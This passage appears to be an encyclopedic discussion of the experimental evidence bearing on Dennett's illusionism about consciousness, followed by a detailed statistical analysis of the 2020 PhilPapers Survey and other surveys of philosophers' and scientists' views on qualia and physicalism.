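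The Stalinesque delay would have to last at least 200 milliseconds, which looks testable. Dennett and Kinsbourne imagined asking people to press a button as soon as they experienced a red spot. They expected people to respond about as fast whether or not a green spot followed, and too fast to leave room for the delay. That seems to favour the Orwellian account, but a defender of the Stalinesque account can answer that the brain started the button press unconsciously. Both accounts then fit the timing and everything the person says, and they agree about when and where the brain revises its information. The person can't tell which account is right, because both would feel the same. Dennett and Kinsbourne concluded that the accounts differ only over where to draw a line that doesn't exist, "a difference that makes no difference".

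Dennett and Kinsbourne accepted that two experiences are different when people notice the difference. For example, if the gap between the red and green flashes is a little longer, people report a still red spot, then a green one, and then a sense that the red one must have moved, instead of seeing it move.

They also denied that the brain has to make images of the spot in the places between the two flashes. They thought that once the brain has concluded that the spot moved and turned green, drawing the journey would be a waste of effort, because nobody inside the head is watching. Keuninckx and Cleeremans (2021), in *The color phi phenomenon*, raised a difficulty for this argument. They built networks of 200 simple simulated neurons with random connections and trained each network's output to give the position and colour of a spot. The training included no jumps from one side to the other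 with a change of colour. When they tested such jumps, the outputs of 1,867 of 100,000 networks briefly placed a spot in the middle, in the second colour, before placing it at its final position. Keuninckx and Cleeremans suspected that position and colour had travelled through the network at slightly different speeds.

Keuninckx and Cleeremans argued that if perception is physical, some brain activity must correspond to what the person perceives, however the illusion arises. Dennett could agree, since he thought the brain judges that the spot moved, and a judgement is also brain activity. But Keuninckx and Cleeremans's networks weaken his argument that filling in the gap would be wasteful. No part of the networks is dedicated to filling it in, yet a spot appears in the middle as a by-product. Results from a toy network cannot settle whether human brains do this.

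### The rabbit on the arm

Frank Geldard and Carl Sherrick discovered a similar illusion of touch in 1972. They gave people five quick taps at the wrist, then more in the middle of the forearm, then more at the elbow. According to *The Cutaneous Rabbit Effect* (2017), people felt the taps spread evenly along the arm, as if a tiny rabbit were hopping up it. Dennett and Kinsbourne describe a version with five taps at the wrist, two near the elbow and three on the upper arm, between 50 and 200 milliseconds apart. The taps seem to start moving up the arm at the second one. But when the taps stop at the wrist, people feel all five there, so the later taps must affect where people feel the earlier ones.

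Dennett and Kinsbourne proposed that the brain registers how many taps there were and how far they moved, then settles on the simplest interpretation, that they were evenly spaced. Goldreich and Tong's *Prediction, Postdiction, and Perceptual Length Contraction* (2013) offers a mathematical model along these lines. In this model, the brain has only a rough idea of where each tap landed and expects things that touch the skin to move slowly. Two taps far apart in quick succession would imply fast movement, so the brain's best estimate puts them closer together than they were.

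The illusion also works with flashes of light. When two flashes appear in one place and a third appears farther away, the second can seem to fall between the other two. In *Retracing the rabbit's path*, de Jesus, Ito and Kanematsu (2024) moved the second flash, and in one experiment they put it in the same place as the third. When all three flashes came quickly enough, people still saw the second near the midpoint between the first and third.

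These results fit Dennett's view that the brain infers a sequence of events and does not simply replay it. Some evidence about where in the brain the illusion happens is less favourable to him. *cutaneous rabbit hops outside of body* (Bownds 2010) quotes a study that cites brain imaging linking the illusion to activity in the primary touch area, where the brain keeps a map of the body's surface. If the in-between places on that map become active, the brain seems to be doing some of the filling in that Dennett thought unnecessary. The same study found that people can feel the rabbit hop off the body onto an object they are holding. The object has no skin, so activity on a map of the skin can't be the whole explanation. Dennett could add that activity on the map is only how the brain records its conclusion, but then it is hard to see what evidence of filling in he would accept.

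### Missing what is in plain view

Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997), in *To See or Not to See*, studied how well people notice changes in ordinary photographs. They showed a picture for 240 milliseconds and a blank screen for 80, repeated this, and then showed an altered version of the picture. The two versions alternated until the viewer spotted the difference or a minute had passed. The changes were large, such as a railing behind two people moving up and down, or a helicopter changing position.

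Ten viewers needed an average of 17.1 alternations, almost eleven seconds, to find a change in something of marginal interest, such as the railing, and more than eighty for some pictures. For things of central interest, they needed an average of 7.3. Rensink and colleagues had classified the objects by asking five other people to describe the scenes. Without the blank screens, viewers needed only 1.4 alternations, under a second. A change normally causes a flicker of movement that draws the eye, but when the whole screen blinks, that signal is lost. A cue word naming the changed object made the search much faster, so the viewers could see the objects well enough once they knew where to look.

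Rensink and colleagues concluded that people never build a complete, detailed picture of a scene in their heads. If they did, comparing one picture with the next should be easy. This supports Dennett, who thought most of the detail stays in the world, where we can look at it when needed. But Rensink and colleagues also proposed that the brain briefly holds things it is not attending to, then overwrites them with the next image. A viewer might then have a rich experience of the railing in both positions but miss the change because she has kept nothing to compare.

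In *Gorillas in our midst* (1999), Simons and Chabris followed up 1970s experiments in which people watched one group of ball players and ignored everything else. In their best-known film, a woman in a gorilla suit walks in among the players, faces the camera, thumps her chest and walks off after nine seconds on screen. According to Noba's *Failures of Awareness*, half the people counting passes by the team in white did not notice her. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness.

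People who miss the gorilla may still take something in. *Did you perceive the invisible gorilla after all?* (Young, 2024) reports new experiments that found signs of awareness in people who had not knowingly seen an unexpected object. Block's supporters can say that these people had an experience they couldn't report. Dennett's can say that the object affected their brains too little for them to be conscious of it, or that they were slightly conscious of it. Such results count against the simplest reading of the gorilla film, that half the viewers took in nothing of the gorilla.

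### Sperling's letters

When George Sperling briefly showed people arrays of nine to twelve letters in 1960, they could report only a few. But if a cue straight after the flash told them which part of the array to report, they could name all the letters in that part. Since they didn't know beforehand which part it would be, they must have taken in nearly all the letters, at least for a moment. Block thinks they were conscious of all the letters but could get only a few into a form they could report, so experience "overflows" access.

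In *Consciousness cannot be separated from function* (2011), the psychologist Michael Cohen and Dennett gave another explanation. They suggested that the brain stores the letters unconsciously until the cue directs attention to some of them. Before the cue, people are conscious of the few letters they are attending to, and of the presence of others that they couldn't name. Cohen and Dennett pointed to a version of the experiment in which some of the items were shapes that only resembled letters. People still said that they had seen nothing but letters. Cohen and Dennett argued that people should have noticed the fakes if they had been conscious of the identity of every item.

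Studies of reading gave a similar result. If a computer tracks a reader's eyes and replaces every word except the one she is looking at with a row of Xs, she doesn't notice, though she notices at once if the other words are simply missing. She is conscious that there is text around the word she is reading but not of what it says. Cohen and Dennett thought this also explained why the rest of a scene doesn't seem dark when someone stares at one thing. People focus on one item but spread some attention thinly over everything else, which gives them a coarse impression that they can report. So in their view this impression isn't an example of experience without access.

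Cohen and Dennett also argued that no experiment could ever support Block's position. They imagined surgeons cutting all the connections between the colour areas of a patient's brain and the rest of it, while leaving the activity inside those areas unchanged. On some theories, that activity is enough for him to experience colour. Victor Lamme, for example, thinks experience arises when visual areas pass signals back and forth among themselves, whether or not the parts of the brain responsible for attention and memory join in. When shown a red apple, the patient says he can see an apple but no colour. If red used to make him tense, it no longer does, because that reaction depends on other parts of his brain. Lamme and Block would have to say that he experiences red without knowing it. Cohen and Dennett could see nothing that would count against this claim, and concluded that theories of this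 kind lie outside science.

Their objection does not apply to every experience that people can't report. A completely paralysed patient can still listen, remember and decide what she would say, so she has access to what she hears.

Block's side can reply that if back-and-forth signalling distinguished seeing from not seeing wherever people's reports are clear, it would be reasonable to rely on it where there are no reports. Cohen and Dennett answered in advance that the patient's attention, memory and speech are also at work in the clear cases, so nobody can tell whether the signalling alone would be enough. This is a real difficulty for Block, but it also affects their account of Sperling. They say that the uncued letters remained unconscious because people can't report them, but Block also expects people to be unable to report them.

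Dennett had also changed his approach. In 1992 he and Kinsbourne discussed people who say they clearly saw every letter in a brief display but can name only some. They said that the question of whether these people failed to perceive the other letters or quickly forgot them has to have an answer only if there is a Cartesian Theatre. In 2011 Dennett was willing to say that the letters were unconscious until the cue. He could reconcile the two positions by saying that the uncued letters never gained enough influence in the brain to count as conscious, but that relies on his own theory of consciousness, which Sperling's results don't establish.

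### Draining the colour from a scene

Cohen, Botch and Robertson (2020), in *The limits of color awareness during active, real-world vision*, tested how much colour people see away from the point they are looking at. They put 160 people in virtual-reality headsets and had each person look around five lifelike scenes, such as a symphony rehearsal or dancers in a street, for twenty seconds each. Seven seconds into the last scene, the headset began slowly draining the colour from everything outside a circle that followed the person's gaze. For the final eight seconds, everything outside the circle was grey.

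Immediately afterwards, the experimenters asked participants whether they had noticed anything strange, then asked more pointed questions, ending with one about colour. They tested four sizes of circle, with forty people for each.

| Radius of the coloured circle | People who did not notice the loss of colour |
|---|---|
| 10° | 30% |
| 17.5° | 50% |
| 25° | 65% |
| 32.5° | 83% |

A circle with a radius of 10° is about 10 centimetres in radius at arm's length and covers less than 5 per cent of what a person can see. When the experimenters put people back into the scene and told them what to look for, everyone could see the grey and was astonished to have missed it, so the limits of the eye did not explain why they had. In a second experiment, twenty people tried to notice the colour disappearing, and on average they still missed it when it began more than about 37.5° from the centre of their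 gaze.

Cohen and a colleague found much the same with photographs in another 2020 study, described in Discover's *How Much Color Do We Really See?* They left the centre of each altered picture alone and turned the rest grey or gave it the wrong colours, such as a red swimming pool or blue trees. Among people looking for faces in the centre, 75 per cent missed the distortion, compared with 40 per cent of those judging whether the scene was indoors or outdoors.

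Cohen and colleagues considered whether their viewers might have seen the grey and forgotten it, or seen it without being able to report it. They thought it might be logically impossible to rule out either possibility in an experiment that depends on what people say afterwards. They still thought it more likely that people never noticed the grey, because it would be surprising to forget so quickly that nearly the whole world had lost its colour, and because earlier experiments designed to separate forgetting from not noticing had favoured not noticing. This is a sensible argument against forgetting, but it has no bearing on Block's suggestion that people experienced the grey and the experience never reached the systems that produce reports.

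Newer experiments give limited support to the view that experience is rich. People can judge how varied a set of colours is without attending to it and without doing any worse at their main task, which some researchers take as a sign that they see more than they attend to. Hawkins, Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Color diversity judgments in peripheral vision*, confirmed this for the centre of vision, but found that people who were paying little attention judged colours towards the edges less well. Their confidence fell along with their accuracy, so they had some idea of how poorly they were seeing, which shows that people don't always overrate what they take in.

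### Mistaken about what?

Cohen and colleagues suggested two possible reasons why people feel surrounded by colour when they notice so little of it. The brain may fill in colours at the edges of vision from what it has already learned about the place, or the feeling may be wrong, with nothing filled in, as Dennett thought. *How Does Peripheral Vision Feel Rich?*, a review of this research, leaves open whether the brain reconstructs the edges all the time or only when they matter to what the person is doing. At a conference in May 2026, Zivsak, Mynick and colleagues presented evidence that memory of a scene makes people more aware of colour at the edges of their vision (*Predictive scene memory enhances peripheral color awareness during active vision*).

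The two explanations differ on what the viewers in the headsets got wrong. If their brains filled in the colour, their experience really was colourful to the edges and they were mistaken only about the display, but if nothing was filled in, they were mistaken about their own experience. Filling in would not do much to support the claim that introspection is infallible, because people also believe that they are seeing the colours in front of them, and on this explanation much of what they take for seeing is the brain's guess. Either way, people are often wrong about how much of a scene they are seeing, and the experiments on change blindness show that they are also wrong about how readily they would notice if it changed.

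Dennett used such errors to weaken people's confidence in what they say about their own minds, and they are evidence against the view that introspection is never wrong. They are much weaker evidence for illusionism. Illusionists think that a woman in the headset also misjudges her experience when she looks straight at a red coat. Someone who believes in qualia can say that she has fewer of them than she thought, and that the coat still looks red to her in the way she says it does. In each of these experiments, researchers found the error by comparing what people said with something they could check, such as the number of letters on a screen, the place where a tap landed or the colour of a pixel. They have nothing similar to compare with her report of how the red feels.

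## The 2020 PhilPapers Survey: design and results

Philosophers who know the same arguments and experiments still disagree about qualia. The main source of figures on how many take each side is the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which Chalmers ran with David Bourget, a philosopher at Western University in Ontario. Chalmers is one of Dennett's best-known opponents, but he and Bourget chose the questions after a long public consultation, and respondents stayed anonymous unless they asked otherwise.

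### Who took part

Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, report that they drew up a list of 7,685 people to ask. Of these, 6,112 were in Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, where they included every permanent or tenure-track member of a philosophy department that awarded bachelor's degrees and had at least four members. The other 1,573 were in other countries, where they included only philosophers who had published in English and whose departments had at least four such philosophers.

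The survey ran online from 15 October to 16 November 2020. Bourget and Chalmers emailed everyone on the list and sent reminders after about ten and twenty days. 1,785 people completed the survey, a response rate of 23 per cent. Another 487 agreed to take part but did not finish. Bourget (2021) announced the results a year later in *Results of 2020 PhilPapers Survey*.

More than half of the respondents (1,004) worked in the United States, and 1,430 described themselves as analytic philosophers, compared with 113 who chose the continental tradition. There were 1,365 men and 357 women. About a fifth (355) listed philosophy of mind as a specialism. Bourget and Chalmers acknowledge that both the respondents and the questions lean heavily towards English-language analytic philosophy. Dennett's arguments belong to that tradition, so this skew matters less for counting his supporters than it would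 for many other topics.

The survey also asked respondents which dead philosophers' names they would use to describe their own work. Lewis was chosen by 117 respondents, Quine by 107, Sellars by 16 and Rorty by 13. Dennett was still alive in 2020, so the survey doesn't show how many respondents would have called themselves Dennettians.

### How people answered

Everyone answered the same 40 main questions. Bourget and Chalmers wrote another 60, often more specialised, and assigned each of them at random to a sixth of the respondents. Each person therefore had to answer 50 questions and could choose to answer the rest. 522 people stopped at 50, and 925 completed all 100. The question about consciousness was one of the 60, so about 300 people had to answer it, and most of the others who did so were volunteers.

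For each question, respondents could "accept" an answer or "lean toward" it, and the published percentages add the two together. They could also rate several answers separately, write in a different view, or reply that the question was too unclear or had no true answer.

Because people could endorse several answers, there are two ways to count. An inclusive figure for functionalism counts everyone who accepted it or leaned toward it, even if they also endorsed another answer. An exclusive figure counts those who endorsed only functionalism. Inclusive figures can add up to more than 100 per cent. The main tables leave out people who skipped a question or said they did not know enough about the issue.

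### The consciousness question

PhilPapers' *Survey questions* gives the question as "Consciousness: functionalism, eliminativism, dualism, panpsychism, or identity theory?" The survey offered no definitions and no separate answer for illusionism. In a planning document, PhilPapers (2020) had considered adding four answers, including idealism, the view that reality is fundamentally mental, and mysterianism, the view that humans may never be able to understand how consciousness arises.

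The question reached 1,154 people. Of these, 134 skipped it or said they were not familiar enough with the issue, which left 1,020.

| Answer | Inclusive share | Exclusive share | Inclusive count | Exclusive count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functionalism | 33.0% | 29.5% | 337 | 301 |
| Dualism | 22.0% | 20.0% | 224 | 204 |
| Identity theory | 13.3% | 11.5% | 136 | 117 |
| Panpsychism | 7.5% | 6.1% | 77 | 62 |
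| Eliminativism | 4.5% | 3.8% | 46 | 39 |
| Other | 22.7% | | 232 | |

Eliminativism came last, behind even panpsychism, and functionalists outnumbered eliminativists by about seven to one. Seven of the 46 eliminativists also endorsed another answer. Among respondents who gave a single answer and chose one of the three that materialists usually give (functionalism, identity theory or eliminativism), 39 out of 457 were eliminativists, or about one in twelve.

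Five times as many people gave some other response as chose eliminativism. The most common write-in view, with 12 mentions, was hylomorphism, the Aristotelian idea that the mind is the form of a living body. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* gives "other" as 29.1 per cent because it also includes people who endorsed several answers.

The eliminativists probably did not mean that nobody is conscious. A separate question asked which kinds of thing include some conscious members. Of the 1,092 people who answered, 1,039 said that adult humans include some, and only two rejected this. The respondents to the two questions largely overlapped, so most of the 46 eliminativists must have either agreed that people are conscious or declined to say. This fits Frankish's insistence that illusionists reject a philosophical account of consciousness, not consciousness itself.

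### How exact is 4.5 per cent?

If the 1,020 people were a random sample of a much larger group, the share of eliminativists in that group would probably be close to 4.5 per cent. The usual measure of the uncertainty is the standard error, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share and *n* is the number of people. With *p* = 0.045 and *n* = 1,020, it is about 0.65 of a percentage point. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95 per cent interval of about 3.2 to 5.8 per cent.

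That simple method is slightly inaccurate when the share is close to zero. Wilson's method is better in such cases, and its interval is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* = 1.96. For 46 out of 1,020, this gives about 3.4 to 6.0 per cent.

The interval covers only sampling error, the chance variation in who ends up in a random sample, but these 1,020 people were not chosen at random. More than three quarters of the philosophers on the list did not complete the survey, and many of those who answered the consciousness question had volunteered for extra questions. If eliminativists were twice as likely as other philosophers to take part and answer, the true share would be about 2.3 per cent, well below the interval. If they were half as likely, it would be about 8.6 per cent, well above it. A larger sample would narrow the interval but not remove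 this kind of error.

### Correcting for who answered

Bourget and Chalmers tried to measure two biases. One comes from people who chose to answer more than the 50 required questions. These people were somewhat more likely to be men and analytic philosophers, and less likely to be continental philosophers. To remove this bias, Bourget and Chalmers looked only at the people who had each question among their required 50.

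The other bias comes from who completed the survey. For most of the 7,685 people, Bourget and Chalmers could estimate a specialism from publications and a gender from first names. They found that specialists in metaphysics and epistemology, a PhilPapers grouping that includes philosophy of mind, were 1.54 times as common among respondents as in the whole population. Historians of philosophy were 0.73 times as common, and women 0.77 times. Bourget and Chalmers then gave more weight to answers from under-represented groups and less to answers from over-represented ones.

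These corrected percentages are calculated from a total that includes everyone who skipped the question or did not know enough to answer. Including them lowers every percentage, so the fair comparison is among the last three columns of this table.

| Answer | Main result | Same people, skips counted | Compulsory answers only | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functionalism | 33.0% | 29.2% | 30.9% | 28.9% |
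| Dualism | 22.0% | 19.4% | 17.9% | 15.1% |
| Identity theory | 13.3% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 9.6% |
| Panpsychism | 7.5% | 6.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |
| Eliminativism | 4.5% | 4.0% | 4.2% | 4.0% |

The corrected figure for eliminativism is 4.0 per cent. It differs from 4.5 per cent because the base changed (46 is 4.0 per cent of 1,154), and the two corrections themselves almost cancel out. Dualism falls most, by more than four points. Part of that fall may be because PhilPapers puts philosophy of religion under metaphysics and epistemology, and specialists in philosophy of religion were more likely than others to be dualists.

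The corrected figure is less biased than the original but less precise, because it depends on the roughly 300 people who had to answer the question, about a dozen of whom were eliminativists. Wilson's method gives a range of roughly 2.5 to 7 per cent for a group of that size. The corrections deal only with specialism and gender, so the data don't show whether eliminativists were more or less eager than other philosophers of the same field and gender to fill in a survey that Chalmers ran.

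Question order is another possible source of error, but its effect seems small. People's answers can depend on which question came before, as happened with two well-known problems about a runaway trolley. Bourget and Chalmers found no significant order effect between the consciousness question and the one about which things are conscious, or between the questions about the hard problem and physicalism.

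### Beliefs, zombies and the hard problem

Several other questions bear on the dispute. The figures below are inclusive and leave out people who skipped the question or did not know the issue.

| Question | Answer | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propositional attitudes | Nonexistent | 28 of 794 | 3.5% |
| Is there a hard problem of consciousness? | Yes | 623 of 998 | 62.4% |
| | No | 297 of 998 | 29.8% |
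| Zombies | Inconceivable | 264 of 1,610 | 16.4% |
| | Conceivable but not metaphysically possible | 588 of 1,610 | 36.5% |
| | Metaphysically possible | 393 of 1,610 | 24.4% |
| Mind | Physicalism | 900 of 1,733 | 51.9% |
| | Non-physicalism | 556 of 1,733 | 32.1% |

The question about propositional attitudes is the closest to Paul Churchland's view, since the people who chose "nonexistent" think that there are no beliefs or desires. They made up 28 of 794, a smaller share than eliminativists about consciousness, though the 95 per cent interval is about 2.5 to 5.0 per cent, so the two shares may be equal. Another 333 people saw the question but skipped it or said they did not know enough. Most of those who answered thought of beliefs as representations (46.5 per cent) or as dispositions (31.5 per cent).

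A related question asked what determines what mental states are about. Of the 717 people who answered it, 15.1 per cent chose the "interpretational" account, which says that this depends on how an interpreter could best make sense of the creature. That answer is the closest to Dennett's intentional stance, and it was far more popular than denying that beliefs exist.

Far more respondents deny that there is a hard problem than call themselves eliminativists, who would make up only about a sixth of the deniers even if all of them denied it. Most of the other deniers are probably functionalists or identity theorists who think that explaining what the brain does would also explain experience. Many physicalists must think that there is a hard problem, because the share of respondents who accept physicalism and the share who accept the hard problem add up to 114 per cent. If the same people had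 answered both questions, at least 14 per cent of them would have accepted both.

Dennett thought that people who believe they have conceived of a zombie have not imagined it fully, and the survey answer closest to his view is "inconceivable". Its share was nearly four times that of eliminativism. Respondents could choose it without rejecting felt qualities, because a functionalist can believe in them and hold that anything working exactly like a person must have them. The most popular answer was that zombies are conceivable but not possible, which is the reply many materialists give to Chalmers. After corrections for specialism and gender, with skips counted, 14.0 per cent found zombies inconceivable and 48.5 per cent were physicalists.

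A question about Mary, the scientist in the black-and-white room, would have been more revealing. PhilPapers considered one that included Dennett's answer, that she "learns nothing", but left it off the final list, along with a question about whether introspection is reliable.

### What "qualia theory" measures

One of the 40 main questions was about perceptual experience and asked people to choose between four theories of what perceiving something consists in. Of 1,323 people, 200 (15.1 per cent) accepted or leaned toward the answer called "qualia theory". Because the question was about theories of perception, this result does not show that only about a seventh of philosophers believe in qualia.

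Suppose someone sees a ripe tomato. Sense-datum theorists say that she is directly aware of something red and round in her own mind. Disjunctivists say that seeing a tomato and hallucinating one are fundamentally different states, even if she could not tell them apart. Representationalists say that the character of her experience depends on how it represents the world, for example as containing something red and round. Qualia theorists say that her experience also has qualities beyond anything it represents, such as Block's "mental paint".

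A representationalist may be sure that seeing red has a felt quality, and think that this quality consists in representing something as red. That person would be among the 39.3 per cent who chose representationalism. Dennett's account of the brain as representing red without containing any redness would also fit best there, although he denied that there are felt qualities. So neither this figure nor the 15.1 per cent who chose qualia theory separates people who believe in qualia from people who don't. The 15.1 per cent is also difficult to read as the total number of believers, because 62.4 per cent accepted a hard problem of consciousness, and many of them must have chosen another theory of perception, or none.

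### Do specialists think differently?

Bourget and Chalmers compared specialists with other philosophers on each question, leaving out "other" responses. They found that 27.1 per cent of philosophers of mind considered zombies inconceivable, against 19.6 per cent of other philosophers. Both figures are higher than the 16.4 per cent in the main results because the main results include "other" responses. Without those responses, the share for all respondents would be about 21 per cent.

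Philosophers of mind were also more likely to be physicalists (66.6 per cent to 60.8 per cent) and representationalists about perception (63.8 per cent to 51.9 per cent). Bourget and Chalmers list only statistically significant differences, and they list none for eliminativism or any other answer to the consciousness question. Specialists and non-specialists may still accept eliminativism at different rates. With only 46 eliminativists in total, the test could easily miss a difference of two percentage points, which would be large for a view that about one philosopher in twenty holds.

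Philosophers of cognitive science, who work more closely with psychology and neuroscience than other philosophers do, were less likely to be dualists or to think there is a hard problem of consciousness, and more likely to be physicalists. These correlations are weak, at about 0.2 or below, so there is still plenty of disagreement within the field.

It isn't obvious that specialists' opinions deserve more weight. In philosophy of religion, 78 per cent of specialists who gave a definite answer were theists, compared with 17 per cent of everyone else, and many of them may have chosen the field because they already believed in God. Similarly, people who find consciousness puzzling may be more likely to go into philosophy of mind than people who don't. Bourget and Chalmers note that they can't tell from their data whether specialising changes people's views or people's views lead them to specialise.

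### From 2009 to 2020

The first PhilPapers Survey, in 2009, collected answers from 931 philosophers in 99 leading departments. None of its 30 questions covered theories of consciousness, so the two surveys can't show whether eliminativism has become more or less popular. Its questions about zombies and physicalism had the same wording as those in 2020.

The main results of the two surveys are not directly comparable. The share of respondents who found zombies inconceivable was 16.0 per cent in 2009 and 16.4 per cent in 2020, but the later survey covered many more departments, made it easier to endorse several answers, and left out people who skipped the question. For a closer comparison, Bourget and Chalmers selected 100 departments similar to those in the first survey, where 648 of 2,407 philosophers had responded. They used exclusive figures because, as PhilPapers explains, the 2009 form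 gave people few ways to endorse a combination of views, and they included people who skipped the question when calculating percentages. They also compared the 2009 and 2020 answers of people who took part both times.

| Answer | Similar departments, 2009 | Similar departments, 2020 | Same people, 2009 | Same people, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zombies inconceivable | 16.0% | 13.1% | 18.7% | 16.0% |
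| Zombies conceivable but not possible | 35.6% | 36.9% | 35.9% | 32.3% |
| Zombies possible | 23.3% | 19.9% | 20.2% | 21.7% |
| Physicalism | 56.5% | 57.4% | 61.1% | 59.3% |
| Non-physicalism | 27.1% | 25.8% | 24.3% | 24.9% |

In this comparison, the share of philosophers who found zombies inconceivable fell by 2.9 percentage points in similar departments and by 2.7 points among the same people. Support for physicalism rose by 0.9 points in similar departments but fell by 1.8 points among the same people.

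Part of the fall in the share of philosophers calling zombies "inconceivable" happened because more people gave responses other than the three listed answers in 2020. Bourget and Chalmers allow for this with a measure they call swing, which is the change in how far an answer's share is above or below the average share of all the listed answers to that question. In similar departments, the three zombie answers averaged 25.0 per cent in 2009, and "inconceivable" was 9.0 points below that. In 2020 they averaged 23.3 per cent, and it was 10.2 points below. The swing against "inconceivable" was 1.2 points, less than half of the raw fall. The swing towards physicalism was 1.1 points.

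Changes this small could easily be due to chance. If both sets of respondents were random samples, the 95 per cent interval for the raw change on zombies in similar departments would run from a fall of about six points to a rise of about half a point. The change in physicalism is smaller. Among people who answered both surveys, the swing was 1.1 points against "inconceivable" and 1.2 points against physicalism. Across all questions, most swings in that group were under two points, which Bourget and Chalmers take to support the common impression that philosophers seldom change their minds.

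## Other surveys of philosophers, scientists and the public

The 2020 PhilPapers Survey appears to be the only large survey of philosophers to offer eliminativism about consciousness as an answer. Other surveys have covered related questions, such as whether zombies are possible, whether Mary learns anything when she leaves her room, and whether pain is just brain activity. Some also included neuroscientists and members of the public.

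### How well philosophers know one another's views

Alongside the first PhilPapers Survey in 2009, Bourget and Chalmers ran a Metasurvey, in which philosophers guessed how their colleagues had answered. According to their account, *On the Results of the PhilPapers Surveys*, 727 people took part. They considered offering a prize for the best guesses but decided against it because it might have encouraged people with no idea to guess anyway.

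In *What Do Philosophers Believe?* (2013), Bourget and Chalmers concentrate on the 216 guessers who belonged to the 99 departments they had surveyed. These people greatly underestimated how many colleagues would give "other" responses. Bourget and Chalmers therefore left those responses out and rescaled both the guesses and the real results to add up to 100 per cent. The table gives the answers closest to the dispute about qualia. (The figures for "inconceivable" are what remains after subtracting the other two answers about zombies.)

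| Answer | Average guess | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Physicalism about the mind | 72.4% | 67.6% |
| Zombies inconceivable | 22.5% | 21.4% |
| Zombies conceivable but not possible | 41.0% | 47.5% |
| Zombies possible | 36.5% | 31.1% |
| Representationalism about perception | 41.3% | 54.5% |
| Qualia theory of perception | 25.8% | 21.2% |

The average guesses on physicalism and zombies were fairly accurate, partly because high and low guesses cancelled out. A typical individual was off by 11.7 percentage points on physicalism and by 14.8 points across all the questions. If anything, people underestimated the support for their own opinions, by about 2.5 points on average.

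The 2009 survey did not ask about eliminativism, so respondents did not guess how common it was. The closest parallel is scepticism about the external world, another famous view with few supporters. Its actual share was 5.3 per cent, and the average guess was 13.6 per cent. If philosophers overestimate eliminativism as much, they think it is more than twice as common as it is. One example is weak evidence, but it is a reason to distrust impressions of how common Dennett's view is.

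Bourget and Chalmers thought such mistakes affect how philosophers argue. People can use a view as a premise without defending it if they think most of their colleagues accept it. So if philosophers think physicalism is more popular than it is, dualists will have to argue more than they should.

### Physicalism and religious experience

Yaden and Anderson (2021), in *The psychology of philosophy*, asked a new group the 30 questions from the 2009 survey, along with questions about personality, well-being and life experiences. They emailed 3,683 people, mostly at highly ranked philosophy departments, but others found the survey through a blog and social media, so the exact response rate is unknown. The final sample was the 314 professors, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students who finished it.

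These results can be compared directly with those of 2009 because the questions and the method of counting were the same. Physicalists made up 55.4 per cent of the new group and 56.5 per cent of the old one, while 16.6 and 16.0 per cent respectively found zombies inconceivable. This agreement is a weaker check than it looks, because both surveys drew mainly on leading English-speaking departments and some people may have answered both.

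Yaden and Anderson then looked for links between people's views and their other answers. They tested 70 possible views against each trait, so some links would turn up by chance. To correct for this, they multiplied each *p*-value by 70 and reported only the links that were still significant. They measured the strength of each link with a correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation.

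Physicalists were less likely to have had a profound religious experience that changed the direction of their lives (−0.45), and this was by far the strongest link with physicalism. They were also less likely to be on the political right (−0.22) and more likely to enjoy numerical information (0.20). Age, gender and the five standard personality traits showed no reliable link with any view.

This doesn't show that religious experiences make people reject physicalism. Theism and non-physicalism were also correlated (0.52), and a philosopher might have become religious before or after becoming a non-physicalist. The study also can't show why one materialist accepts qualia and another denies them, because both would answer "physicalism".

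### A poll at a summer institute

The survey that came closest to asking about Dennett's view of Mary had only 28 respondents. They were 25 participants in a summer institute on consciousness and intentionality, supported by the US National Endowment for the Humanities, plus Chalmers and two other philosophers. They filled in a questionnaire at the end of the institute, and the results are on an undated web page, *Philosophy by Democracy*.

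Seven respondents said materialism is true about consciousness and eight said it isn't. Of the thirteen who were agnostic, one leaned towards yes, seven leaned towards no, and five leaned neither way. Only one person denied that there is a deep explanatory gap between physical processes and consciousness. Twelve said the gap exists, ten said it exists but isn't a gap in reality, and four said it exists but could be closed in principle.

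Another question used Chalmers's lettered list of positions. One person chose Type-A materialism, the view that no gap remains once one has explained what the brain does. Chalmers counts Dennett as a Type-A materialist, along with functionalists such as Lewis. Seven chose Type-B, the materialist view that Mary gains a new concept of an old fact, and eight chose Type-F, the view that experience, or something like it, belongs to the inner nature of matter. Six said they couldn't remember the letters.

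Nobody chose Dennett's answer, that Mary learns nothing, or the answer close to Lewis's, that she gains only know-how. Her learning a new fact got 13.5 votes and her learning an old fact in a new way got 11.5, with the halves presumably coming from people who ticked two answers. Yet five people agreed with Dennett that zombies are inconceivable, so in this group, agreeing with him about zombies did not guarantee agreeing with him about Mary.

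The group was not typical, however. Half of those who answered the question about zombies thought they were possible. In the 2009 survey, excluding "other" responses, only 20.2 per cent of specialists in philosophy of mind thought so, compared with 34.7 per cent of other philosophers. People who choose to spend part of a summer studying consciousness with Chalmers may be more inclined than most to find it mysterious.

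### Researchers who study consciousness

Francken, Beerendonk and colleagues (2022), in *An academic survey on theoretical foundations, common assumptions and the current state*, put 22 questions to people at the 2018 and 2019 meetings of the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness, the field's main interdisciplinary society. They report the answers of 166 people who said they did research on consciousness. About 39 per cent were graduate students. Most worked in neuroscience, psychology or philosophy, and 22 per cent were philosophers.

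Francken and colleagues asked respondents whether explaining all the functional and behavioural properties of consciousness would leave something out. This is the usual way of asking whether there is a hard problem, and 67.5 per cent answered "definitely yes" or "probably yes". Dennett held that nothing would be left out. Francken and colleagues warn that some respondents may have understood the question differently, for instance as being about whether consciousness has a function at all.

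Almost the same share, 67.3 per cent, thought there could be a complete biophysical explanation of consciousness. If the same people answered both questions, at least a third of them must have said yes to both. Someone can consistently hold both views if they think, as Block does, that experience may depend on the brain's biology and not only on the roles its states play. But 67.1 per cent also thought that machines have or could have consciousness, which fits functionalism better.

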